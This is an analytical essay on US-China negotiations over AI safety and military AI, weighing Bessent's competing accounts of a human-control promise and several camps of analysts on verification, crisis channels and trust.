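Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view, not as something the two leaders agreed. He had used nearly the same words in his Shanghai speech in July. The account does not mention military decisions, though it records an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability".

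The military promise comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne quotes him in three versions:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first promise would bar a drone from choosing a target by itself, but the third would allow a general to order an invasion and let machines choose every target. None of the promises clearly covers an AI agent that breaks into a foreign water company in peacetime.

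China could easily accept the third version. At the Spanish summit Li had already said that weapon systems must always remain under human control, and China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons covers only machines that nobody can stop. Bessent probably did hear something like agreement, but China has formally agreed to much less than he described. Negotiators who later cited the promise against China would have to rely on an American television interview as evidence.

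The White House and the Chinese government published nearly matching texts on the incident channel in September, so Beijing will put AI agreements in writing when it wants to. There is perhaps a one in three chance that both governments will publish a common text on the role of humans in military AI decisions by the end of 2027.

### How the predictions fare

The cyber record suggested that China would join voluntary texts on AI that set out principles, and it usually has. This correct prediction proves little, because almost any government will sign a statement that requires nothing of it, and the United States signed most of these texts too.

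The more useful prediction was that China would avoid detailed multilateral rules on war but accept a narrow, reciprocal promise to Washington. China's conduct on nuclear weapons in late 2024 fits this well. So do the reasons that, according to Geopolitechs, Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang gave for China's refusal to sign in Spain: vague terms such as "responsible use", a framework that could entrench Western dominance, and China's need for room to develop its own military AI. Chinese diplomats made the first two complaints about cyber rules for years, but they have rarely been as open about the third reason.

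Jin also gave a reason that applied to both countries, arguing that rules on military AI are so hard to verify that each would fear the other was cheating. If this is right, the REAIM refusals are weaker evidence about China in particular than they seem.

The prediction that China will insist on the UN as the forum for AI agreements needs correcting. Its speeches in both fields call the UN the proper forum, but it joined AI texts at summits hosted by the Netherlands, Britain, France and India. Being invited seems to matter more to Beijing than whether the UN is the host. On military AI, Breaking Defense quotes an analyst who thinks China is hesitant to give the General Assembly a larger role and prefers the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva. That group works by consensus, whereas the Assembly can outvote China.

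China's AI commitments are not yet evidence of whether it keeps its word, because almost none is precise enough to break. The closest thing to a test is a pledge by a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, which promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. It missed the deadline, as did several other signatories. China's cyber and arms control records remain the best available evidence of how it would handle compliance and inspections.

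### Analysts who want mutual limits

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some limits on China's AI development in return for modest limits on American capabilities. He would also tighten export controls and keep them out of the AI talks, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Scher and colleagues would go much further, but in stages. Governments would begin by tracking chips, making declarations and researching verification, then test inspections bilaterally before writing a wider treaty.

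The argument for limits is that neither the United States nor China can safely slow down alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how American technology lobbyists have argued that strict safety rules would hand the lead to China, and how the Chinese government has retreated from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A limit that bound both countries would weaken the case against strict rules in each.

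The cyber record gives the idea some support, because the threat of sanctions helped produce China's 2015 pledge. But the export controls in McGuire's combination would stay in place whatever China did, so China would have to accept limits for the sake of safety alone.

Relaxing the controls in exchange for safety commitments would fix that problem, but many American analysts oppose it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says any "chips for safety" deal ought to be rejected, as it was in 2024. Caution is reasonable because a safety promise is easier to withdraw than a shipment of chips. But rejecting the trade also rules out the most likely way of getting inspectors into Chinese data centres. The early stages that Scher and colleagues propose are plausible, but nothing China has done suggests that the country would reach the later ones on the terms now available.

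### Analysts who expect only crisis management

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, expects the dialogue to produce a "crisis management mechanism", with red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters in September that his expectations were "very low", while Jacob Stokes of CNAS saw some room for exchanging information about incidents, according to TNW. But China Daily (2026) quotes Chan arguing that, even without broad trust, the two countries can compete vigorously while reducing the risks they share.

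MacCarthy and Schonander think even Triolo's red lines are too ambitious for now. They favour what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls parallel action. Each government would explain how it tests models and reduces risks, then adopt whatever it found useful from the other's practices, without making its restraint depend on the other's. They base this approach on the 2024 nuclear statement, arguing that Biden and Xi negotiated only its timing and setting because each had already decided, for his own reasons, to keep humans in control.

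Parallel action is probably the best forecast for the next few years. It needs no verification, and it suits a government that mostly keeps promises to do what it already wanted to do. But it cannot produce restraint that either government would refuse if acting alone, so it would not slow a race to train more powerful models. The two sides needed a year to agree on a statement that required no sacrifice from either, so a list of red lines on cyber operations will take longer.

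Even a technical exchange can go wrong if either side sends the wrong people. At Geneva in May 2024 the American team was technical and the Chinese team was political. The Carnegie Endowment says the Chinese officials were mainly interested in lifting export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander report a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a top Communist Party leader, to the next talks. His presence would give China's delegation more authority but wouldn't by itself add anyone with experience testing AI models.

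### Analysts who think China cannot be trusted

R Street would talk to China but would not sign an agreement. It argues that if breaches are hard to detect, an agreement constrains the party that honours it and gives an advantage to the one that cheats. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union joined while secretly expanding its weapons programme. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and feared that talks would lead to theft of intellectual property. The disagreement does not follow party lines, since James Lankford, a Republican, supported a dialogue, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to one.

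The cyber record partly supports the sceptics, since China's 2015 promise on commercial espionage broke down within a few years. A limit on AI research would probably break down too if nobody could observe the research.

But R Street's argument is about undetectable cheating, so it would apply equally to American promises. The United States also kept hidden access to foreign networks, and it has its own incentives to cheat on a cap on AI training. The argument is a good reason to reject a limit that can't be verified, but not to refuse an incident channel, where a dishonest partner gains little beyond a few technical details, or a chip count that would catch a large violation.

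Distrust of China is also convenient for American companies. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, notes that Silicon Valley leaders cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, although the strongest pressure seems to come from each other. The companies may still be right about China, but their claims deserve the same scrutiny as Beijing's claims about American backdoors.

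### Chinese scholars who blame unclear American aims

Chinese scholars often see Washington as the main obstacle. Xiao argues that the United States asks to discuss shared risks while treating China's AI development itself as a threat and adding sanctions and controls. The Fudan University researchers make the same case, citing the May summit. Trump first said that chip controls "didn't come up", then that they did and "something could happen on that". The researchers consider chips the easiest test of whether either side is sincere.

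China raised AI as an area for cooperation when the leaders met in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS reports that they did not discuss it in depth and that no talks had followed by May 2026. In September 2026 Washington was asking the G20 to write no AI rules while seeking an arrangement with Beijing to stop AI-linked cyberattacks. TNW argues that the two positions are consistent because a voluntary channel is not a set of rules, but a Chinese official could reasonably be unsure what the United States wanted.

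However, American ambiguity doesn't explain China's reluctance on the military AI texts, which dozens of other governments had written and were willing to sign. China was also vague in the cyber talks, where it asked for binding obligations without drafting a treaty on state conduct. Xiao concedes that Beijing has likewise not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for the AI dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape most of the proposed agenda.

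Xiao also advises governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The advice is sensible, though the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite new American chip restrictions. Beijing could address some American suspicion by publishing its own definition of a serious AI incident, which would require no concession from Washington.
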